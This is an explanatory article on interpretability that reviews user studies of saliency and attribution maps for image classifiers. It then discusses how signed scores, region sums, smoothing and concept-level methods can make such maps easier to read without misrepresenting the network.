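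Image complexity is a less likely explanation. Photos of huskies and foxes both usually show an animal outdoors, so there is little reason to think the fox photos were much busier. But the researchers measured the complexity of the maps, not the photos, so they can't rule it out. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel concludes that attribution maps don't work in complex scenarios but are good enough to find biases in simpler ones. This fits the results if "complex" describes what people have to work out, but it doesn't show that a busier photo makes a map less useful.

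### Judging whether a network is right

Maps could also help people catch a network's mistakes. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photos with the network's predicted label and its confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some participants saw photos from all of ImageNet, and others saw only photos of dogs, which the network had sorted into 120 breeds.

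One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw a map, one from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of the photo that best preserves the network's confidence. A fourth group saw a map from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw three similar training photos of the predicted class instead of a map. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

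| Shown in addition to the confidence | All of ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For the dogs, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or with the similar photos than with the confidence alone. The small drop with Grad-CAM wasn't significant.

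A third of these photos were adversarial, meaning slightly altered to fool the network, and another third were ordinary photos that it got wrong. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy for ordinary photos, with the network's right and wrong answers in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. However, a map that did not depend on the classifier helped too, so at least some of this gain may have come from drawing attention to the main object rather than from explaining the network. For the dogs, people did worse than the automatic rule, whether they saw only the confidence or a heatmap as well.

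Again, the images in the harder task weren't obviously busier. The dog photos come from ImageNet too, and Nguyen and colleagues think people struggled because most of them don't know the breeds. They also note that heatmaps often highlighted a broad area of the dog's body without showing which feature distinguished the breed, the same problem as with the foxes.

Their examples do include some crowded photos. In one, a cauldron was among several objects that could have given the photo its label. A training photo of nearly the same scene helped people accept the correct label. Heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the network was right or wrong, so they were little help in judging its answer. These examples suggest how clutter could matter, but they don't measure its effect.

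The study also casts doubt on using a map's match with the object's location as a substitute for testing people. Three measures of this match had correlations between −0.12 and 0.22 with how often people judged the label correctly. People often answered correctly even when the map missed the object, perhaps because they could still see the whole photo.

Expertise didn't make Grad-CAM more useful than the similar photos. In a separate test with 11 machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar photos were right 76.7% of the time. These groups are too small to say much about the size of the difference.

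The study provides less evidence about detailed pixel-wise maps, whose positive and negative scores often alternate from pixel to pixel. Nguyen and colleagues tried the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful, so the main results concern smoother maps.

### Noticing features without understanding the network

Maps can change what people look at without helping them much to predict a network's output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photos. For each photo, participants saw 12 similar examples, including some the network had got wrong. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples.

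People with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra photo out of 14. People with maps were no more confident in their predictions.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those with maps, 83.9% of the features named were ones a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among those without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this focus could distract people from properties of the whole photo, such as contrast or lighting, which can affect the network but have no single location.

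Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy. They predicted a correct answer 67.3% of the time, but the network was correct on only 42.9% of the photos. Maps of animals that the network had missed were especially unhelpful because they usually highlighted very little. Such a map shows that the network found little evidence for the animal, but not which features it would have needed to detect it.

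In pilot studies, people found the task very confusing when the class kept changing, so the researchers used only two classes in the main study. This suggests that explaining many objects in the same photo could be harder still, but the study didn't test this.

Even so, a simple choice doesn't guarantee that people will read a map correctly. In the earlier experiment with captioned photos, people saw four examples with maps from integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, then rated the importance of the photo and the caption. They had only these two parts to compare, but did hardly better than guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method's maps gave the right impression, the other method's maps did not.

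Attribution maps don't always help on simple images either. Nguyen and colleagues mention an experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas in which integrated gradients did not significantly improve people's guesses of age from photos of faces.

### Objects, rooms and landscapes

The closest thing to a comparison between image types comes from Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. They hid 95% of each photo and tested whether people could recognise the scene from the rest. The photos were of three types:

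- objects in a landscape (lighthouses and windmills)
- rooms (offices and dining rooms)
- open landscapes (deserts and wheat fields)

They chose the visible 5% in four ways. Two used data from an earlier group of 25 people, who had looked at the photos while classifying them and had outlined the parts they considered most relevant. The other two used Grad-CAM and XRAI, both applied to the same network. XRAI divides a photo into segments and ranks them by their integrated gradients.

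In the second experiment, 24 people saw a label such as "office" and then decided whether the visible part of the image matched it. Wrong labels always came from the same type of scene as the image, so people couldn't rule out "office" just because they saw sand. The table shows how often they made mistakes.

| Image type | Where people looked | What people outlined | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
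| Objects | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Rooms | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Landscapes | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |

When the images showed rooms instead of single objects, people's mistakes more than doubled with XRAI but fell by more than half with Grad-CAM. According to Müller and colleagues, Grad-CAM often selected the bottom of a lighthouse and left out the top, which is easier to recognise. In dining rooms it tended to select the dishes on the table, which showed which room it was. XRAI tended to select uniform areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs and dark computer screens, and these were hard to identify on their own.

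The pattern was similar when 32 people rated, from 1 to 10, how well each visible part showed its scene. Grad-CAM scored 6.7 for objects and 7.2 for rooms, while XRAI fell from 8.6 for objects to 4.5 for rooms.

The number of objects alone didn't explain how many mistakes people made. They made more mistakes with the landscapes than with the rooms, although the landscapes consisted mostly of large, uniform areas. This was true even when other people had chosen the visible part. A small piece of a desert may be hard to tell from a small piece of a wheat field.

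This experiment keeps the task more constant than the comparison between huskies, leaves and foxes does, but it measures whether people can recognise a scene from the highlighted part, not whether they understand the network. If a network recognised lighthouses by the coastline, a faithful map would highlight the coast, so people might do badly at recognising the scene from it.

A direct test would add objects to the same photos while keeping the network, its reasoning and the question for participants the same. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) doesn't provide this comparison. Its 200 participants saw maps made for text prompts that they couldn't see, and every photo contained at least two different objects, so there were no single-object photos for comparison.

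### Do people understand negative colours?

The way a map is displayed affects how people judge it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps fitted an outlined object. One group saw heatmaps, another saw contour lines, and a third saw masks that showed only the areas above a cut-off. Participants saw nine versions of each map with different display settings and selected those that fitted.

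As the real overlap between map and object increased, the number of versions people accepted rose almost twice as fast with heatmaps and contours as with masks. People seemed to use the extra shades to discount weakly highlighted areas, which a mask can't distinguish from strong ones. They were also more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little, so in a crowded photo they might overlook attribution that spills onto neighbouring objects. The colours ran from 0 to 1, so the experiment didn't test how people read negative scores.

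None of the studies described here tested whether people understand negative colours or whether showing them helps. Alqaraawi and colleagues used LRP maps that showed evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue. But they compared these maps with no maps, so the small gain in accuracy could have come entirely from the red areas. They didn't report whether participants understood the blue ones.

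Readers can misread blue in several ways. Many ordinary heatmaps use it for low values, so people may take a strongly negative area to be unimportant. They may also assume that blue always marks an object that counts against the class, although it can come from a filter that compares neighbouring pixels. The amount of blue in these maps could also be misleading, because the researchers used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which fixes the balance between positive and negative relevance at each neuron regardless of how strong the positive and negative contributions were.

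The other studies provide even less evidence on this question. Colin and colleagues used the size of the gradient for the plain gradient maps and removed negative values from the Grad-CAM maps. They don't say how they coloured any negative scores from the other methods. Müller and colleagues showed only the top 5% of each photo, without colours for the scores.

To test whether signs help, researchers could show the same attributions to three groups, keeping the signs for one, deleting the negative scores for another, and using absolute values for the third. They could then ask people whether covering a region would raise or lower the output, and check the answers by running the network on the covered image.

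## What makes such maps easier to read without misreporting the model?

Every way of making an attribution map easier to read removes something from it, such as the signs, the fine detail or the variation between nearly identical images. This is harmless only if the removed part is irrelevant to the reader's question. The best way to check is usually to change the image or the network and see how the output changes.

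### Displaying both signs

Suppose the positive scores on an object add up to +60 and the negative scores to −55, while those on the background add up to +3 and −7. The net total is 1 and the gross total is 125. The table shows what each kind of display would contain.

| Display | Object | Background | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 115 | 10 | Which scores lowered the output |
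| Positive scores only | 60 | 3 | Negative scores of −62 in total |
| One panel for each sign | 60 and 55 | 3 and 7 | The net total |
| Signed map with printed totals | +60 and −55 | +3 and −7 | None of these |

A positive-only map is fine for someone who only wants to know what raised the output. To check whether the negative scores matter, one can set all the pixels with negative scores to their baseline values and run the network again. In this example, a linear model's output would rise from 1 to 63 above the baseline output, so the positive-only map omits something important. If the output barely changes, the negative scores had little combined effect.

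Separate panels for positive and negative contributions preserve both, but they need a common scale so that −7 doesn't look as strong as +60. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues call the general requirement graphical integrity, meaning that the picture should accurately represent the relative sizes of the attributions.

Shrinking a map to fit a page can also change it. If a program averages neighbouring scores of +100 and −99, the result is 0.5, but if it takes the absolute values first, the result is 99.5. The shrunken map can therefore look almost blank or very bright, depending on whether the program takes absolute values before or after averaging.

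A signed map with its net and gross totals printed beside it is the safest default. The totals are trivial to compute, and the reader can see from them that the colours represent 125 units of gross attribution for an output change of 1.

### Adding up the scores in each region

In this example, the object's scores sum to +5 and the background's to −4. These two numbers are much easier to read than thousands of pixels, and they still add up to the net total of 1. But if we split the object into its positive-scoring and negative-scoring halves, the three regions sum to +60, −55 and −4. The cancellation ratio is 0.992 for the pixels, 0.889 for the two regions and 0.992 for the three.

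These sums are all correct, but the choice of regions determines how much cancellation the reader sees. It helps to choose the regions from the photo before looking at the map, and to print each region's positive and negative totals next to its sum. An object with totals of +60 and −55 then looks different from one with +5 and 0, although both sum to +5.

Covering the whole region and running the network again gives another measure of its importance. Let *u* be the change in output from showing only the region on the baseline image, and *v* the change from showing only the rest. Any remaining change, *w*, is a joint effect of the two:

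$$f(x) - f(x') = u + v + w$$

Covering the region lowers the output by *u* + *w*. The region sum is *u* plus the part of the joint effect *w* that the attribution method assigns to the region. The drop in output therefore equals the region sum if the method assigns all of *w* to the region, or if the region and the rest contribute independently. In the second case, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give exactly *u*, as long as the covered pixels take their baseline values.

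Covering a region and showing it alone can give different measures of its effect, even in a very small network. Suppose the object contributes 5 and the background −4 to a ReLU unit, which outputs 5 − 4 = 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives +5 and −4. Covering the background raises the output from 1 to 5, which matches its score of −4. But covering the object lowers the output only from 1 to 0, because the unit's output can't go below zero, while showing the object alone raises it from 0 to 5.

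Both tests are therefore worth doing, since together they take only a few runs of the network. If their results differ, the region interacts with the rest of the image and no single number describes its effect. Covering the region also avoids the errors from adding large scores of opposite sign, because it uses only the network's outputs.

### Superpixels

Superpixel methods choose the regions automatically by dividing the photo into patches of similar colour. LIME, for example, covers random sets of patches and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. XRAI ranks its segments by their total attribution per pixel. A 100-pixel segment with contributions of +60 and −55 scores 0.05, while a segment of the same size with only +6 scores 0.06. The first segment ranks lower, even though covering its positive pixels could lower the output by 60.

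Superpixels also have a weakness with filters that compare neighbouring pixels. These filters respond most strongly at edges in the photo, and patch boundaries tend to follow those edges. Scores of +100 and −99 at an edge can therefore fall in different patches, so they don't cancel when each patch is summed. XRAI widens its segments by a few pixels to include the edges, which should help.

### Evidence that covers the whole image

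Region sums help less when the evidence is a property of the whole image. Kuturin and colleagues trained a detector for AI-generated product photos that scored 0.9999 on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect. When they converted the generated photos to the file format of the real ones, its score fell to 0.7254, which revealed that it had relied largely on traces of the file format. Such traces can be everywhere in a photo, and no region of a map would show what they are.

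To pass the deletion test, a map of a better detector had to beat maps made without using the detector, such as random noise and a blob in the centre. Methods that cover parts of the image and rerun the detector did best, and no version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage. An ensemble map that scored regions passed on both edited and fully generated photos. It took 12.4 seconds per map, compared with 44.9 seconds for occlusion.

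The regional map also matched the edited areas better than any other map did, but only as well as the blob in the centre. A good match with the edited area is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects the detector. The outlines of the edits were also imprecise. For one editing tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the part the tool was supposed to change. Deleting the highlighted area tests the detector more directly, though Kuturin and colleagues stress that passing this test is not enough to show that a map is faithful.

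### Averaging over noisy copies

Smoothing tries to remove the rapid variation in a network's gradients. SmoothGrad, from 2017, adds random noise to the photo many times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

Here *n* is the number of copies and *ε*ₖ is the noise in copy *k*. With enough copies, the result is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, which outputs the original network's average output over noisy copies of the image. The map is therefore accurate for the original network only to the extent that the blurred network behaves like it.

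Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input hardly misreports the layer that multiplies *x* by 1 + 0.01 sin(1000*x*). The gradient swings widely, but averaging it over noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 gives almost exactly 1, which describes the layer well because its output stays so close to *x*. But if a network recognises a leaf by its fine veins, noise could wipe out the veins, and the average would then describe a network that doesn't detect them. Running the network on the noisy copies is a simple way to check for this. If the output changes a lot, the smoothed map describes behaviour that differs from the network's behaviour on the original image.

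### DAVE and vision transformers

DAVE, Wróbel and colleagues' method for vision transformers, treats each layer's attention weights and other multipliers as fixed, which leaves the unstable operator variation out of the gradient. For the layer above, this gives a gradient between 0.99 and 1.01 without any averaging. DAVE then averages over copies of the photo that are flipped, shifted by up to 10%, rotated by up to 20 degrees and made noisy. The researchers chose this range of angles because the networks' class probabilities changed relatively little within it.

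Holding the multipliers fixed can hide a pixel that affects the output only through them. Suppose a layer multiplies pixel *b* by a weight equal to pixel *a*, and both pixels are 1. With the weight fixed, *b* gets credit for the whole output of 1 and *a* gets none, although blacking out *a* would reduce the output to zero. Averaging over altered copies of the image doesn't correct this, because the gradient for *a* is zero in every copy. In a real transformer, a patch that influences the attention weights usually also passes on information directly, so it is unlikely to disappear completely from the map. Covering a region of the image that is dark on the map and running the network again would show whether that region mattered.

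Wróbel and colleagues tested the maps on 500 grids of four photos. In the main text they describe the test as checking where the highest score falls, but in the appendix they define it as the share of positive attribution that falls on the right photo. Spreading the attribution evenly would give 25%. SmoothGrad scored between 30.2% and 34.3% on the four transformers, about the same as gradient times input and far below DAVE. Adding noise and averaging therefore can't explain DAVE's advantage, though the flips, shifts and rotations might.

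On single photos, the score was the share of positive attribution that fell inside a box around the object. DAVE scored between 78.6% and 83.4%. This ranged from 2.2 percentage points below the best competing method to 2.6 above it, so DAVE's lead was much less clear than on the grids.

Neither test counts negative scores, so a map with +60 and −55 on the object gets the same result as one with only +60. In a third test, the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, and the class probability fell most slowly with DAVE. But the lowest-scoring pixels can include strong evidence against the class, and deleting that also keeps the probability high, so a slow fall doesn't prove that the deleted pixels were irrelevant.

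### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

Myana and colleagues reduce noise by dividing up the output in a different way. Like integrated gradients, their method follows a path from the baseline to the image. At each step, it measures how much the output changes and shares out this change among the pixels:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k \frac{e^{g_{i,k}^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_{j,k}^2/\tau}}\,\big(f(x_k) - f(x_{k-1})\big)$$

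Here *g*ᵢ,ₖ is the gradient for pixel *i* at step *k*. A larger τ makes the method share out each change more equally, and the paper mostly uses τ = 3. The shares add up to 1 at every step, so the method satisfies completeness.

This removes most cancellation by design. In the edge detector, the gradients are +1 and −1. Their squares are equal, so the two pixels each get half of the output, +0.5, instead of +100 and −99. A score can be negative only if the output falls at some step along the path, so the signs no longer show whether a pixel itself raised or lowered the output.

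Even a pixel that the network ignores gets a share of the attribution. If we add a third pixel with a gradient of zero to the edge detector, the scores with τ = 3 are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26. Integrated gradients would give the third pixel zero. This problem is easy to test for, since changing the ignored pixel never changes the output.

The table shows results for ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as the highest-scoring pixels appear. Overlap measures how well the bright area matches the object's outline. Instability is the largest relative change in the map after a small change to the image, divided by the relative size of that change. IDGI divides each change in the network's output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients.

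| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 102.3 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 18.7 |
| Entropy-regularised | 0.489 | 0.162 | 1.1 |
| Entropy-regularised, with gradient signs | 0.311 | 0.251 | 41.6 |

SmoothGrad shows why it is risky to judge a map by how tidy it looks. It had the second-best overlap on five of the six networks in the main experiments, but the worst insertion score on all six. IDGI had good insertion scores but very poor overlap. It puts most of the attribution on a few pixels, which can cover only a small part of an object even if they are all inside it.

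The entropy-regularised method did well on both measures, though its insertion scores were about the same as IDGI's on most networks. Its large gain in stability is harder to interpret, because a map that gave every pixel the same score would be perfectly stable but uninformative, and this method moves towards such a map as τ grows. Two of the paper's three stability measures, and its measures of noise, also improve if all the scores become smaller. The instability measure in the table corrects for the size of the scores, and the new method still did best on it for most networks, but on a vision transformer for pet photos it scored 26.0, the worst of the six methods.

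Myana and colleagues also tried multiplying each pixel's share by the sign of its gradient, as in the last row of the table. The overlap improved on all six networks, but the insertion scores got worse. They explain that gradients in the background tend to change sign along the path, so the background's scores cancel and the object stands out more. But the network may still respond to those background pixels, so cancellation can make a map look better while hiding pixels that affect the output.

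The paper's most direct check uses the artificial birds from *FunnyBirds*, where one can remove a wing or a beak and measure the effect. The table shows the average correlation, calculated from the paper's results, between each part's score and the effect of removing it.

| Network | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Entropy-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
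| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

On the transformer, smoothing helped a lot, and simple SmoothGrad did about as well as the newer method. But on ResNet-50 it made the ranking of the parts worse, so no smoothing method is safe to apply to a network without checking it on that network first.

### Hidden features instead of pixels

Another approach attributes the output to features inside the network, which can be easier to name than pixels. Researchers tried this with a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. They attributed the network's estimate of its chance of completing the level by applying integrated gradients to the third of its five convolutional layers, with a baseline in which the whole layer is inactive.

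They then combined the layer's 32 channels into a few features, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The technique for combining them can't handle negative numbers, so they separated the positive and negative scores first. Their interface shows the two sets of scores in separate panels, one for good news and one for bad news, and uses colour to identify the feature. A reader can see that a buzzsaw lowered the estimate without working out what a patch of red pixels represents.

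The attribution was also very concentrated. In one hand-picked frame, the ten largest combinations of position and feature made up more than 80% of the gross total. The researchers blurred the scores over nearby positions so that stronger attributions would appear as larger spots, though this made their locations somewhat less precise.

The signs of some scores were still hard to explain. The buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score right next to it, possibly because of correlated inputs like the coin and the wall. In another frame, the network mistook the player for a buzzsaw, and its estimate briefly dropped from 94% to 85%. Most features in that frame had both large positive and large negative scores, and the researchers had no good explanation. The frames where a network makes strange mistakes may therefore be the hardest to explain, even with named features.

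To check that the features were real, they edited the network so later layers could no longer use the buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.20% of levels to them. The feature was clearly important, but the network must also have detected buzzsaws in ways the interface didn't label as such.

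This approach also depends on the network having features that people can recognise. When the researchers trained networks on only 100 levels, they rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable. With 100,000 levels, they rated between 70% and 96% as interpretable. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could partly guess how many levels a network had seen.

### Both signs in the same channel

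A channel can contribute positively at some positions and negatively at others, so its contributions can cancel in the total, just as they can when summed over a region. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured this in ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photos. They used integrated gradients to calculate each channel's contribution to the highest logit and added up the positive and negative contributions separately.

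In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this correlation weakened in later layers. The researchers suggest that early channels may need both signs to remove correlations between neighbouring parts of the image, which fits the behaviour of filters that compute differences. The weaker correlation in later layers suggests that maps from those layers should contain less cancellation, although a correlation doesn't show how closely the positive and negative totals match.

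The CODEC method then looks for groups of channels that contribute together across many photos. This step keeps only positive contributions. According to a formula in the paper's supplement, it first adds up each channel's contributions over all positions and then removes the negative totals. A channel with +60 and −55 would enter the analysis as +5, and one with +55 and −60 would be left out.

Switching off channels in these groups shows that they matter. For the class "black widow", switching off the top 2% of channels from the two most relevant groups greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class and hardly affected others. CODEC also needed to switch off fewer channels to achieve this than a similar method based on how active the channels were. But the experiment tests only the positive contributions that the method kept. To check the negative contributions it discarded, one could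 switch off channels with large negative totals and see whether the logit rises.

CODEC removes even more from its pictures. It keeps only the positive contributions of the selected channels, averages the colours, filters out noise, multiplies the brightness by seven and clips it, so every pixel above a seventh of the maximum appears at full brightness. The pictures can show which parts of a violin a group of channels responds to, but not how strongly each part contributed or what counted against "violin". Melander and colleagues say future work could include the negative contributions.

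### One map for each concept

Concept relevance propagation makes a separate pixel map for each hidden channel. It works like LRP, but lets relevance pass through only one chosen channel on its way back to the image. It shows each map next to examples from other photos where that channel was important. The maps and examples might show that a bright patch on a cyclist comes from a channel for wheels rather than one for clothing.

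The channel maps add up to the full map, so they can also reveal cancellation between channels. If one channel gives a pixel +5 and another gives it −4, the full map shows only +1. However, the method has the same weaknesses as the LRP rule it uses. With a positive-only rule, for example, the −4 would never appear.

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* applies the idea to networks that outline or locate objects. Ordinary maps for these networks often resemble the predicted outline or box, so the reader learns very little from them. Separating the channels showed that the networks also used background features.

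Channel names can be wrong, because one channel may respond to several things. In CoinRun, the feature for coins also responded to a white square in the corner of the screen that showed the player's speed. Switching a channel off shows whether it matters for the output, but finding out what it detects requires changing the image, for example by removing the coin and leaving the white square.
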